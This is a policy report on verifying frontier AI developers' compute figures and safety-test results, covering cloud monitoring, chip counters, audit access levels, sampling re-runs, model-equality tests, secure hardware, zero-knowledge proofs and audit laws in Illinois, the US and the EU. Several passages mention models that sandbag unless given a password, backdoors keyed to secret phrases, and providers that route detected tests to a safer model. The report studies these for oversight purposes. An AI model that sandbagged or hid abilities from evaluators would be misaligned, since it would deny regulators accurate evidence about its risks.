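Twice-yearly reports may come too late for a compute threshold, since a 90-day run could start and finish between them. Ansari describes an alternative in which the provider tracks each customer's chip-hours and issues a warning when they reach a set fraction of the threshold. The provider need not see the customer's code or data. It knows the hours precisely but may have to estimate utilisation, so it should assume a figure near the top of the usual range. Assuming 50% utilisation, the provider would issue a warning set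 at half the US threshold about 39 days into the example run.

The provider can also check power use, network traffic and chip activity for the pattern typical of AI training. Software trained to recognise this pattern was 95% accurate across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested the software on customers who disguise their work.

Cloud reporting would cover some leading developers much better than others. According to Epoch AI, cloud partners own nearly all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory get theirs from their parent companies, so the company filing the report would share the developer's interest in the result.

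### Counting operations inside the chip

Chips could count the operations. The H100 already has counters that do this, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and software with access to the chip's firmware can reach them. Ansari considers them useful if the chip's owner cooperates but weak against an owner who wants to cheat.

More secure designs add a separate processor in a tamper-resistant enclosure. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), this processor records how much computing went into each intermediate result and attaches a verifiable "receipt". Later processors add their own work to the total without counting anything twice. Because the model's weights also carry receipts, a developer could not restart the count by stopping training halfway and presenting the rest as training for a new model. The receipts do not have to reveal the data or the model's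 design.

These designs are years away from practical use. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and that enough of the new chips would be in service four years after that. If work began now, a regulator could start relying on the controls between 2032 and 2034.

Ansari's taxonomy covers 20 hardware measures. These are his ratings for the ones most relevant to checking training compute:

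| Rating | Measures |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud records, recognising training by its pattern if customers cooperate, rough power monitoring, site inspections |
| Near term | Identity checks on cloud customers, chip registries, recognising training that a customer has disguised |
| Needs research and development | Secure counters in chips, repeating parts of a training run, attestation of a whole training run |
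| Speculative | Requiring cryptographic approval from several parties before a run can start |

The ratings are one author's judgement of the published literature, and chip companies may have made progress in private. Still, Ansari usefully distinguishes a company evading a domestic law from a state cheating on a treaty. A company is more likely to alter software or rearrange its work than to cut open thousands of chips. He concludes that domestic regulation can work with cloud records, identity checks and other measures that are ready or nearly so, while treaties between rival states need the technology that is furthest from ready.

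### One large run or many smaller ones

A single huge training run is easier to detect because it needs very many chips in one place for months. Belfield argues that regulators can focus on the five to ten companies able to pay for such infrastructure. A run at the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP is harder to find, because about 3,000 of the example chips at 40% utilisation could complete it in 96 days while drawing only 4 megawatts.

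Splitting a large run also makes it harder to find. If the developer divided the 30,000-chip run equally among ten cloud companies, each would see at most 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 12% of the US threshold. Banks face the same problem when criminals split a large payment into small ones to avoid reporting rules. To find the run, the regulator would have to identify the real customer and its affiliates and combine the providers' records for them, or rely on an employee to report it.

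This kind of evasion is difficult for now because chips in different places exchange data slowly. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections, but it is unclear whether the method can keep up with frontier models (Ansari). A developer can more easily stay at one site and describe successive parts of a run as unrelated projects. To check this, a regulator could require a digital fingerprint of the weights at the start and end of every large run. If the fingerprint at the end of one run matched the fingerprint at the start of a later one, the later run had continued the earlier one. A developer could defeat this comparison by altering the weights slightly between runs, so the examiner would also need to compare some of the weights themselves.

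However a developer arranges the work, it has the best evidence of how much compute it used. A law could therefore presume that a model is covered if the hardware estimate, assuming 50% utilisation, exceeds the threshold, and let the developer rebut the presumption with its logs. To do so, the developer of the 30,000-chip run would have to show that its chips had averaged less than 43% utilisation.

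## Checking test results without access to the model's internals

A regulator that has confirmed a developer's compute figure still has to check the developer's test results, usually without seeing the model's weights. What an outside tester can confirm depends on what the developer lets it see and do.

| Access | What it can confirm | What it cannot confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Documents only | What the developer claims, and whether the claims fit together | That any result is true |
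| Queries to the finished product | That the product gives a dangerous answer to a particular request | What the model could do without its filters |
| Queries with safeguards switched off | That the model itself can do a dangerous task, and how much the filters block | That a failure is due to inability and not to weak prompting or deliberate underperformance |
| Permission to train the model further | That a little extra training brings out a dormant ability | That more training, or better data, would not bring it out |
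| Sight of reasoning text and output probabilities | That the model mentioned being tested, and how likely it was to give a particular answer | That the written reasoning is what led to the answer |
| Weights inspected on the developer's premises | That the stored file is the one tested, and some of what the model has learned | That customers get the same file, or that an ability is absent |

The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define the term. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels. "Black-box" access lets testers send queries and read the answers, and can include switching off filters or reading the model's reasoning. "Grey-box" access also lets them see output probabilities and some internal activity, and train the model further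 on their own data. "White-box" access gives them full access to the model's internals.

Output probabilities help testers measure how likely a rare dangerous answer is. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving a particular dangerous answer. A tester who can only send queries needs about 30,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A tester who can see these probabilities can calculate the chance directly by multiplying the probabilities of each token, though only for that exact wording.

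Outside testers need enough time as well as access. The Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside testers had only about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, testers can run existing tests but can rarely build new ones or repeat those that went wrong.

### The dispute over query-only access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that queries alone cannot support a rigorous audit, mainly because a model accepts far too many inputs for anyone to try them all. Suppose a model behaves dangerously only when a prompt contains a secret three-token phrase. Meta's Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, which allows about 2 × 10^15 such phrases. Trying them all at a thousand queries a second would take about 67,000 years.

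Testers who can only query a model have to guess which inputs matter, and their guesses affect the result. They also cannot examine the model separately from its filters, and a model's explanation of its answer is often not the real reason for it.

Access to the internals allows better methods. A tester can calculate how each small change to a prompt affects the chance of a harmful answer, then follow the most promising changes. Further training, sometimes on only a few examples, can reveal abilities that safety training had only suppressed. Testers can also look for knowledge inside the model. For example, to find out whether a chatbot flatters users according to their politics, they can check whether its internal activity differs between conservative and liberal users. If no classifier can use that activity to tell the two groups apart, this is better evidence of even treatment than any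 list of sample conversations.

The case is convincing for hidden flaws but less so for ordinary dangerous abilities, which testers can often find by asking the model. Casper and colleagues also concede that methods for reading a model's internals are imperfect. One of their examples is that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from researchers who developed them on an open model and then tried them on the closed one. This only partly supports their case, because a tester limited to queries can do the same.

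Developers mainly object that deeper access could expose trade secrets and help attackers. Researchers have used output probabilities to work out details of a closed model's size and design. Testers who train a model further, or probe its filters, learn how to get past its protections. Someone who tests models for several companies may also carry know-how from one to another. Google told EU lawmakers in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, a claim that Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated.

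Casper and colleagues answer that testers can use the internals without taking them away. Testers could develop their methods on a dummy model, then send their programs to run on the real one while its weights stay on the developer's servers. Or they could work in a secure room at the developer's offices, as nuclear inspectors do at the plants they visit. Confidentiality agreements could bind them, as they already bind financial auditors. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly hire each other's researchers.

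These measures reduce the risk but do not remove it. The results of a harmless-looking analysis can sometimes reveal the weights, so somebody has to review what the testers take out. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, prefer on-site inspection but consider it infeasible for now. They list the tests that each intermediate form of access allows. A tester needs only queries to check how a model handles unfamiliar material, some view of its internals to search for hidden triggers, and nearly full access to trace how its parts produce an answer.

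*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that query access is the minimum for an informative audit. Queries test the system as it will behave in use, work on any design and carry less risk than deeper access. This is compatible with much of what Casper and colleagues say, because a minimum need not be enough for the most dangerous models. A law could guarantee auditors query access to every covered model with its safeguards off, and require deeper access when a model nears a capability threshold.

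### Re-running a random sample

The simplest way to check a test report is to repeat some of the tests. Suppose a developer reports the results of 1,000 attempts at various tasks.

1. The developer files every result, with its prompts and settings, before it knows which ones the regulator will check.
2. The regulator picks results at random.
3. A tester repeats those attempts on the same version of the model and compares the outcomes.

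If 5% of the reported results are false, each pick has a 95% chance of landing on a true one. The chance that 59 picks all miss the false results is:

0.95^59 ≈ 4.8%

Re-running 59 tests gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false result. The number of re-runs needed hardly changes if the report contains 10,000 results instead of 1,000.

This calculation assumes that every false result fails to reproduce and every true one succeeds. Language models are less predictable, because their words are selected partly at random. Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable* that even when the random choices are fixed, rounding differs with the software and with how many requests the chips process together. A rounding difference can change one word, which can alter everything after it.

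If 2% of honest results fail to reproduce by chance, an honest developer would have at least one mismatch in 59 re-runs 70% of the time. The regulator therefore has to tolerate a few mismatches, which means re-running more results. If it re-ran 200 and investigated whenever eight or more didn't match, it would wrongly investigate an honest developer 5% of the time and catch a developer with 5% false results 97% of the time.

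Noise can also hide a false result. A developer might report failure on tasks that the model solves half the time. Re-running one of these tasks has a 50% chance of exposing the false report, so the regulator needs 119 re-runs instead of 59, even if honestly reported results always reproduce.

Re-running a random sample of tests is unlikely to catch a single falsified result, however important it is. If one result in 1,000 is false, a sample of 59 has only a 6% chance of including it. The regulator should therefore re-run every test whose result decides whether the model passes, and sample the rest. It also needs the developer to keep the tested version available after newer ones replace it. The regulator cannot use re-runs to find tests that the developer left out of its report, or to tell that an accurately reported test was weak.

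### Tests the developer has not seen

A regulator can look for weak or rigged tests by running its own. Suppose a developer reports that its model broke into 5 of 50 programs, but the model breaks into 15 of the 50 programs in the regulator's secret set with the same number of attempts. If the two sets were equally hard, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in 40. To check this assumption, the regulator can run both sets on an open model that nobody has trained for either.

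Test tasks are hard to keep secret because queries to a closed model normally run on the developer's own servers. The developer can record each task and train the next model on it. A regulator that relies on queries should therefore use each task in only one test, write new ones regularly and keep some in reserve.

A dishonest company could also recognise the test as it arrives. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a provider could match incoming questions against known benchmarks, answer those with the advertised model and send all other questions to a cheaper one. A developer could use the same trick to give a regulator a safer model than its customers get. New questions sent from ordinary customer accounts and mixed with normal traffic are much harder to recognise as tests. This method can test the product only with its safeguards on, because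 a request to switch off the filters identifies the tester.

### Whether the model on sale is the one tested

After release, the regulator can compare the answers customers get with those it recorded during the official test. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this comparison as a statistical test of whether both sets of answers could have come from the same model.

Their best method sends the same 25 prompts to both models, about ten times each, and limits answers to 50 tokens. It then counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. The test score is:

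average matches within set A + average matches within set B − 2 × average matches between A and B

Suppose two answers from the tested model match at 12 positions on average, and so do two answers from the model on sale. If an answer from the tested model and an answer from the model on sale also match at 12 positions on average, the score is 12 + 12 − (2 × 12) = 0, as it should be for identical models. If they match at only 10, the score is 12 + 12 − (2 × 10) = 4.

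To judge whether a score of 4 could be due to chance, the tester shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates the score each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce a score as high as the real one, the tester concludes that the models differ. In the median case, this method detected alterations such as compression or hidden watermarks 77.4% of the time. When Gao and colleagues tried it on 31 commercial services offering Llama models in 2024, 11 served models that differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than $1.

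The method detects a complete swap well but may miss a subtle or partial one. Cai and colleagues found that with smaller models it detected compression less than 20% of the time. Classifiers they trained to tell compressed models from the originals by their text did no better than chance. Output probabilities gave stronger evidence, but in March 2025 several providers, including Anthropic, did not supply them.

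The comparison is harder still because a provider may legitimately change a model's hidden instructions or the amount of randomness in its answers without changing the model. *API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, adjusted older tests to allow for such changes. In an audit of 200 requests, the adjusted tests never detected a provider that sent 10% of requests to another model. These tests included a version of Gao and colleagues' test and the test from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), which checks where a service's answer falls in a ranking of answers from the genuine model.

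The company's own method first adjusts for shifts that affect every answer, then counts the individual answers that are very unlikely under the claimed model. At the same 10% rate, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It wrongly flagged services that ran the claimed model no more than 6.9% of the time. But in one setting, where the substitute was an earlier release of the same model, it never detected the substitution. The method also requires the claimed model's weights, so a regulator without them would need the developer to calculate the scores.

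A mismatch is a good reason to ask the developer what has changed, but the test cannot prove that a developer was deceptive or honest. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used Gao and colleagues' test on resellers of well-known models and found one whose "GPT-5" differed from OpenAI's. It warns that passing does not certify a service as faithful, because the test covers only the prompts that the auditors tried.

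### A fingerprint of the weights

A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, provides much firmer evidence when someone can examine the files. Before testing, the developer runs the file of weights through a standard calculation that produces a short string of characters, and gives the string to the regulator. Changing a single weight would produce a completely different string. Nobody with a practical amount of computing could work out the weights from the string or find a different file that produces it.

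If a dispute arises, an inspector can recalculate the fingerprint from the developer's stored file. A match shows that the file has not changed since the developer lodged the fingerprint, but not that the testers' queries went to that file or that customers' queries do. A developer could lodge the fingerprint of one model and connect the testers to another. To rule this out, an inspector has to watch the file being loaded, or the hardware has to produce evidence of which file was loaded.

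Developers often compress a model before release by storing its weights with fewer digits. This also changes the fingerprint, even if the model behaves almost identically. Developers should lodge a fingerprint for every version they test or sell, and for the filters, hidden instructions and test software, since each of these can change the results while the weights stay the same.

### Tests inside secured hardware

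Some processors can run a program in a sealed area whose memory is encrypted, so that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter it. The chip can also sign a statement identifying the program it loaded, which is called an attestation. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, combine these features into a way to test a secret model with secret questions:

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test program and its questions.
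2. The secured hardware starts a published program and signs a statement identifying it. The developer and the auditor both check the signature.
3. The developer sends in the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends in the encrypted test. Neither can read the other's material.
4. The hardware runs the test in isolation and releases only the overall score.
5. It signs a record linking the fingerprints of the weights and the test to the score, and publishes the record in a public log.

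The same system can cover the model the developer sells. If the developer also serves customers from secured hardware, the hardware can check the model's fingerprint against the public log before loading it and sign each answer. The hardware can also compress the model and certify that the smaller version came from the original.

This keeps the developer from seeing the questions, so the regulator can reuse them. It also ensures that the fingerprint belongs to the model that took the test.

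The prototype ran a small model, a compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on ordinary processors rather than AI chips. It produced 1.84 tokens a second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, while an AI chip without the protection produced 202 tokens a second at $0.12. The summary of *Attestable Audits* puts the cost at 21.7 times that of an AI chip, but that figure is for ordinary processors without the protection. At the prices above, the protected prototype cost about 48 times as much as the AI chip per token.

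Suppose the hacking test with 20 attempts at each of 50 programs uses 100,000 tokens per attempt, or 100 million in all. At the prototype's speed, one machine would need about 630 days and $5,800, compared with about six days and $120 for the unprotected AI chip. The delay matters more than the money, which is trivial next to the cost of training a frontier model. Schnabl and colleagues expect AI chips with built-in protection to reduce the overhead to as little as a factor of five. In 2025, however, the protection did not extend across several chips, so a model too large for one chip could not run with it.

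Everyone involved must also trust the hardware's manufacturer, or in the prototype's case Amazon, which supplied the secured system. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from such hardware. Running the test on equipment from several suppliers would make the score more trustworthy, because a cheat would have to defeat the security of every system. But it would also put the weights and questions at greater risk, since they could be stolen from any of the systems.

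### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove mathematically, without relying on trusted hardware or revealing the weights, that a model with a given fingerprint produced a given answer to a given question. The developer encodes every step of the calculation as equations and commits to all the intermediate values. Random checks on those equations would expose a false step with near certainty, so the verifier does not need to repeat the calculation.

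The method requires a lot of computation because a model performs billions of steps for each token. *zkLLM*, a system from 2024, took 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, though checking the proof took only 2.4 seconds. These measurements come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), which proposes a check that needs much less computation because it examines only randomly chosen parts of the calculation. Each check takes about 12 milliseconds but reveals some of the model's weights.

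Proving time depends heavily on software and hardware. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), ordinary processors took 526 seconds to prove 16 tokens for GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model with under a billion parameters. Solberg took 92.5 seconds on one recent graphics chip to prove 4,096 tokens for a model with 32 billion parameters. That is still more than 40 times as long as running the model, but it costs only 6.4 cents.

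The largest model in this work is Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. Anthropic's FlashProve system, which Solberg describes, proves Maverick's output on a single H100 chip while hiding the weights. FlashProve processes about 111 tokens a second, but by default each proof covers only the one token that follows a 1,024-token passage. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) puts the proving time at 71 to 93 times the time a standard eight-chip system takes to read the same text.

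| System | Largest model | Measured speed | Hides weights | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestable Audits | 8 billion parameters, compressed | 1.84 tokens a second | Yes | Relies on the hardware supplier |
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 388 seconds per run (7 billion) | Yes | Slow |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds per 4,096 tokens | No | Can leak weights after many proofs |
| FlashProve | 400.7 billion | About 111 tokens a second | Yes | Proves one token per passage by default |

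Both Sable and FlashProve produce proofs for a slightly different model from the one customers normally use, because the proofs need exact whole-number arithmetic and commercial models round during their calculations. Sable's version of the 32-billion-parameter model chose the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. FlashProve's version differed from its original at 7–9% of positions. Over a long hacking attempt, the proved version and the original would soon take different paths, even if their overall success rates were similar. On two other models, Sable's versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on general knowledge and mathematics tests. A regulator would need the same comparison for dangerous abilities before it accepted such a proof.

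Song proposes proving the commercial version directly, allowing for rounding and checking a random sample of the calculation. The method is new, and its main measurement, 450 seconds, is for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. With its default settings, it would accept a response even if just under half the calculation was wrong. That may be enough to catch a company that uses a cheaper model, but it is too lenient for a safety test.

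Proofs become more practical when combined with random sampling. Proving all 100 million tokens of the hacking test with Sable would take 26 days on one chip and cost about $1,600, assuming the test is split into passages of 4,096 tokens. (Longer passages cost more per token.) It would also take about 24,400 proofs, and Solberg estimates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000. If the developer first lodged fingerprints of all 1,000 attempts and the regulator then chose 59 at random, proving those would take 37 hours, $92 and about 1,400 proofs. Because the arithmetic is exact, the regulator would not have to allow for chance mismatches.

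Solberg still recommends Sable only for open models. For a closed model, a regulator could start with secured hardware and ask for zero-knowledge proofs of the few answers that matter most.

### What no outside test can show

A proof that a model failed 1,000 hacking attempts does not establish that the model cannot hack, because a stronger test might still reveal the ability. Casper and colleagues note that, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee how a system will behave.

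A model might also fail a test on purpose. A developer could train it to do badly on hacking tasks unless the prompt contains a password, and every method that relies on its answers would then give an accurate low score but miss the hidden ability. Training the model further or examining its internals might reveal the ability, but neither is certain to. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for audits, and only at the highest could auditors rule out significant deception by the company. They consider the top two unachievable with current methods.

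Outside tests also cannot reveal models that the developer never submitted or results that it left out. A company could pass every check on its public model while its staff use a more capable one, or run a test ten times and report only the best result. Inspectors can look for both in the company's records.

Given these limits, a law should require testers to certify what they tried and what happened, since they cannot honestly certify that a model is unable to carry out a cyberattack. For example, a tester could certify that a team with stated skills, access, tools and computing budget made 1,000 attempts to get a model with a given fingerprint to carry one out, and that none succeeded.

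## Auditors: access, independence and competence

An outsider usually has to read a developer's records and question its staff to find the tests that the developer left out of its report. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an auditor. The FRONTIER Act would require the same nationally and add a more demanding review for the largest companies.

### Following a framework and having a good one

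An auditor can check whether a developer followed its own safety framework, or judge whether the framework is good enough. In the earlier example, the developer's framework requires safeguards only if the model makes at least 40 successful attacks on 50 programs. The model makes 32, and the developer releases it without safeguards. An auditor checking compliance would find nothing wrong, while one judging the framework would ask why 32 successful attacks were too few to require safeguards.

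A compliance audit can make the more careful company look worse. Suppose a rival promises safeguards for any model with 10 or more successes but installs them a week after release. Its auditor must report a deviation, while the first developer gets a clean report for a model that never has safeguards.

Compliance is easier to audit well than the adequacy of the testing, because the developer's framework sets the standard. Two competent auditors with the same records should agree on whether a developer made the 20 attempts per program that it promised, though they could reasonably disagree about whether 20 is enough. Compliance audits become more useful once a regulator sets minimum requirements for frameworks, because the auditor then checks the company against terms the company did not choose.

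### The Illinois audit

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it the first state law to mandate independent safety audits of frontier models.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with section 10. That section covers the promises in the developer's framework, lists ten topics the framework must address, requires transparency reports and summaries of the risks of internal use, and prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor can therefore report that a framework omits a required topic, such as the security of model weights, but the Act does not require the auditor to assess how good that security is. The audit need not cover incident reporting, which is in a different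 section.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Nobody licenses auditors or approves the developer's choice, so an accounting firm that had once hired a suitable subcontractor might qualify.

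The auditor may see "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. The developer may require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises, and may restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of documents. The act does not expressly give the auditor a right to interview staff or run tests on a model. An uncooperative developer could refuse both by arguing that "materials" means only documents.

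The signed report must contain:

- whether the developer has substantially complied
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations for improvement
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority
- the names of the people who did the audit, any conflicts of interest and how the auditor managed them
- the method used and the kind of information reviewed

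Assessing internal controls goes a little beyond checking compliance. A company might have followed every rule last year and still have nobody with the power to stop a release, and the auditor would have to describe that weakness.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Those officials can request access to the report, but the developer may redact it then too. The act also exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from public records requests, so its drafters evidently expected officials to obtain some. An express right to the full report would make clear that officials can see it unredacted. Redactions that protect trade secrets from competitors need not apply to a regulator with a duty of confidentiality.

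The first audits may have little evidence about frameworks to examine. The duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor both start on 1 January 2028, and the Illinois General Assembly set no deadline for finishing an audit. An auditor hired that January would have almost no record of compliance with an Illinois framework to check, although a developer already covered by California's law would have two years of practice under a similar one. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that the act as a whole takes effect a year earlier. The act sets no later start for transparency reports or summaries of internal-use risk, so the auditor could check a year of those.

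### The federal bill's two reviews

The FRONTIER Act's compliance audit copies much of the Illinois wording. In the bill text on Representative Trahan's website, the auditor checks only whether the developer complied with its framework, so the audit does not expressly cover false statements or transparency reports. The right of access is wider and includes records, staff and systems as well as documents. One clause gives the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security a redacted report on request, but another requires developers to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of any document they redact for publication. Deleting the first clause would remove the conflict.

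For the second review, a "very large" developer would have to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO) to judge whether its precautions are good enough. The IVO would decide whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", the bill's test of benefits against risks. It would assess internal use as well as released models.

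The IVO would decide how often to report, but at least every six months. The procedure has four steps:

1. The IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, which makes it harder for the developer to negotiate away a finding before the regulator sees it.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO what it has done or plans to do about each recommendation.
3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether that is adequate.
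4. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary that includes the opinion, and publishes a redacted version of the report.

The IVO must report within seven days of concluding that a model has improved or that new information undermines an earlier finding. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, for example to check the IVO's work or to follow up an incident.

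The bill gives an IVO stronger rights than a compliance auditor has. The developer's security rules must be "narrowly tailored", and the IVO must describe any material limit on its access in its report. That disclosure requirement would be just as useful in Illinois, because readers should be able to tell whether an auditor who found substantial compliance saw every record or only a tenth of them.

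To get a licence, an organisation would submit a plan describing its tests, methods, staff and subcontractors, and how it would keep up with the technology. The Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is "adequate to ensure" that the models it assesses reach the acceptable level. If that condition is read strictly, an honest applicant might be unable to meet it, because no current test can ensure that a model is safe. An honest applicant could more easily meet a requirement that the plan be reasonably likely to detect serious shortfalls.

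An IVO would lose its licence if:

- its plan was materially misleading
- it departed from the plan in a way that impaired its work
- it lost its independence from the industry
- its methods became obsolete
- it broke its other duties under the bill
- a model it had verified fell short of the acceptable level

The last ground has an exception for an IVO that identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This encourages candour, but it also encourages IVOs to recommend every conceivable precaution, since a longer list is more likely to include the one that mattered. Requiring IVOs to rank their recommendations would make long lists less useful as protection.

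Losing the licence would be the main threat to a careless IVO, because the bill protects it from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that followed its duties and the regulator's rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. Some protection is reasonable because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, auditors have far less money than developers and might refuse to examine the riskiest systems if one mistake could bankrupt them. But they want any protection to depend on good practice and oppose blanket immunity. The bill would protect a negligent IVO even if its negligence had cost lives, although the developer could still be sued.

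IVO reviews could also start late. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, licensing rules would be due around the end of August. The duty to hire an IVO begins a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one with capacity to take on work, so it would never begin if no applicant qualified. If that first license were issued in January 2028, developers would have until January 2029 to hire an IVO, and the first report could arrive as late as July 2029.

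### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission can investigate a developer without waiting for the company to appoint an auditor. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can demand the documentation developers must keep under the act and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model if that information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The office can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through the developer's interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

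| Feature | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act compliance audit | FRONTIER Act IVO review | EU Articles 91 and 92 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Did the developer comply with section 10? | Did it follow its framework? | Are its precautions adequate? | Does it comply, or does its model pose systemic risk? |
| Who picks the reviewer | Developer | Developer | Developer, from licensed bodies | Commission |
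| Access | Necessary materials | Materials, records, staff, systems | The same, with limits disclosed in the report | Documents, information, model, source code |
| Frequency | Yearly | Yearly | At least every six months | When the Commission decides |
| Regulator sees the full report | Unclear | Yes, though one clause conflicts | Yes | The Commission runs the evaluation |

The European procedure prevents companies from choosing their own evaluators, but a developer could go years without an evaluation if the AI Office was short of staff or saw no reason to start one. Regular private audits and an official power to investigate therefore work well together. The audit reports would help the regulator decide what to investigate, and the possibility of an official evaluation would discourage auditors from ignoring problems.

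Brundage and colleagues also want private bodies to do most of the auditing and governments to supervise them. They doubt that public agencies can hire enough specialists or keep up with the technology, and they prefer not to concentrate power over AI in one institution. This arrangement depends heavily on good supervision, since an agency without its own expertise cannot tell a thorough audit from a superficial one.

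### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can reach the same conclusion from very different evidence. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The costs below are their rough estimates, and the last column shows what they expected in January.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can detect | Cost | Expected readiness |
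|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries with filters on and off, selected documents, a few interviews | Obvious dangerous abilities, glaring gaps between policies and documents | $300,000–600,000 | Already possible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; some view of the model's internals, computing and decision records, interviews across the company | Sloppy practice, favourable results picked from many | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
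| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, surprise inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate and well-funded deception | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

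The two later dates assumed that significant investment would begin soon. At each level, what an auditor can prove about a model depends largely on technical access, but the levels also differ in what the auditor takes on trust. At AAL-1, the auditor mostly accepts the company's statements. At AAL-2, the auditor gathers evidence directly but assumes that the areas sampled are typical and that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. AAL-4 is the only level at which the auditor plans for a company that will exploit every opportunity to cheat.

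The higher levels examine the whole company because an accurate audit of one product can still mislead. A developer might protect its public chatbot well but run a riskier model internally, or fail to secure the servers that store the weights.

At the end of 2025, most practice was below even the first level. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary customers, and a few had early or privileged access. Evaluators negotiated confidential contracts case by case, and developers sometimes did not name their evaluators. Most evaluators looked at a model once, before release, and paid little attention to how the company made decisions. The paper counts METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits.

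A useful compliance audit under the Illinois law would need to be close to AAL-2. To confirm that a developer followed its testing plan, the auditor has to repeat some of the tests, read the records of the release decision and ask staff whether the paperwork matches what happened. The statute would also permit a much shallower review, and a finding of substantial compliance could read the same after either kind of review. Illinois could easily fix this by requiring auditors to state their level of assurance in the report. If an AAL-2 audit cost $1 million, that would be 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the state's $500 million revenue threshold.

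None of these audits could reach AAL-3 if the developer paid the auditor directly, because the paper's definition of that level requires another source of funding.

### Voluntary access and California's approach

Some developers have offered auditors access without a law requiring it. The White House accord of September 2026 covers external auditing but is voluntary, so if a signatory refused an auditor access, the auditor could not use the accord to demand it in court.

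Anthropic and OpenAI have also pledged to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. Someone who is there every day could watch the company make a release decision, which an annual auditor has to reconstruct from records. Brundage and colleagues include this kind of live review in AAL-3, but that level also gives the auditor authority to examine any system and keeps the auditor's pay independent of the company. An embedded evaluator who lacked either could see a great deal and still be easy to influence or dismiss. A law could make such a pledge a dependable check by protecting the evaluator's access and right to report to the regulator, and by requiring the developer to give the regulator its reasons before ending the arrangement.

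California has focused on the auditing profession, with SB 813 and AB 1405 in 2026. SB 813 began in 2025 as a plan for the state to designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and AB 1405 began that year as a plan for AI auditors to enrol with the state. Enrolment helps the public identify auditors and complain about misconduct, but it does not by itself show that an auditor is competent. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that California still needed to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

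### Finding enough competent auditors

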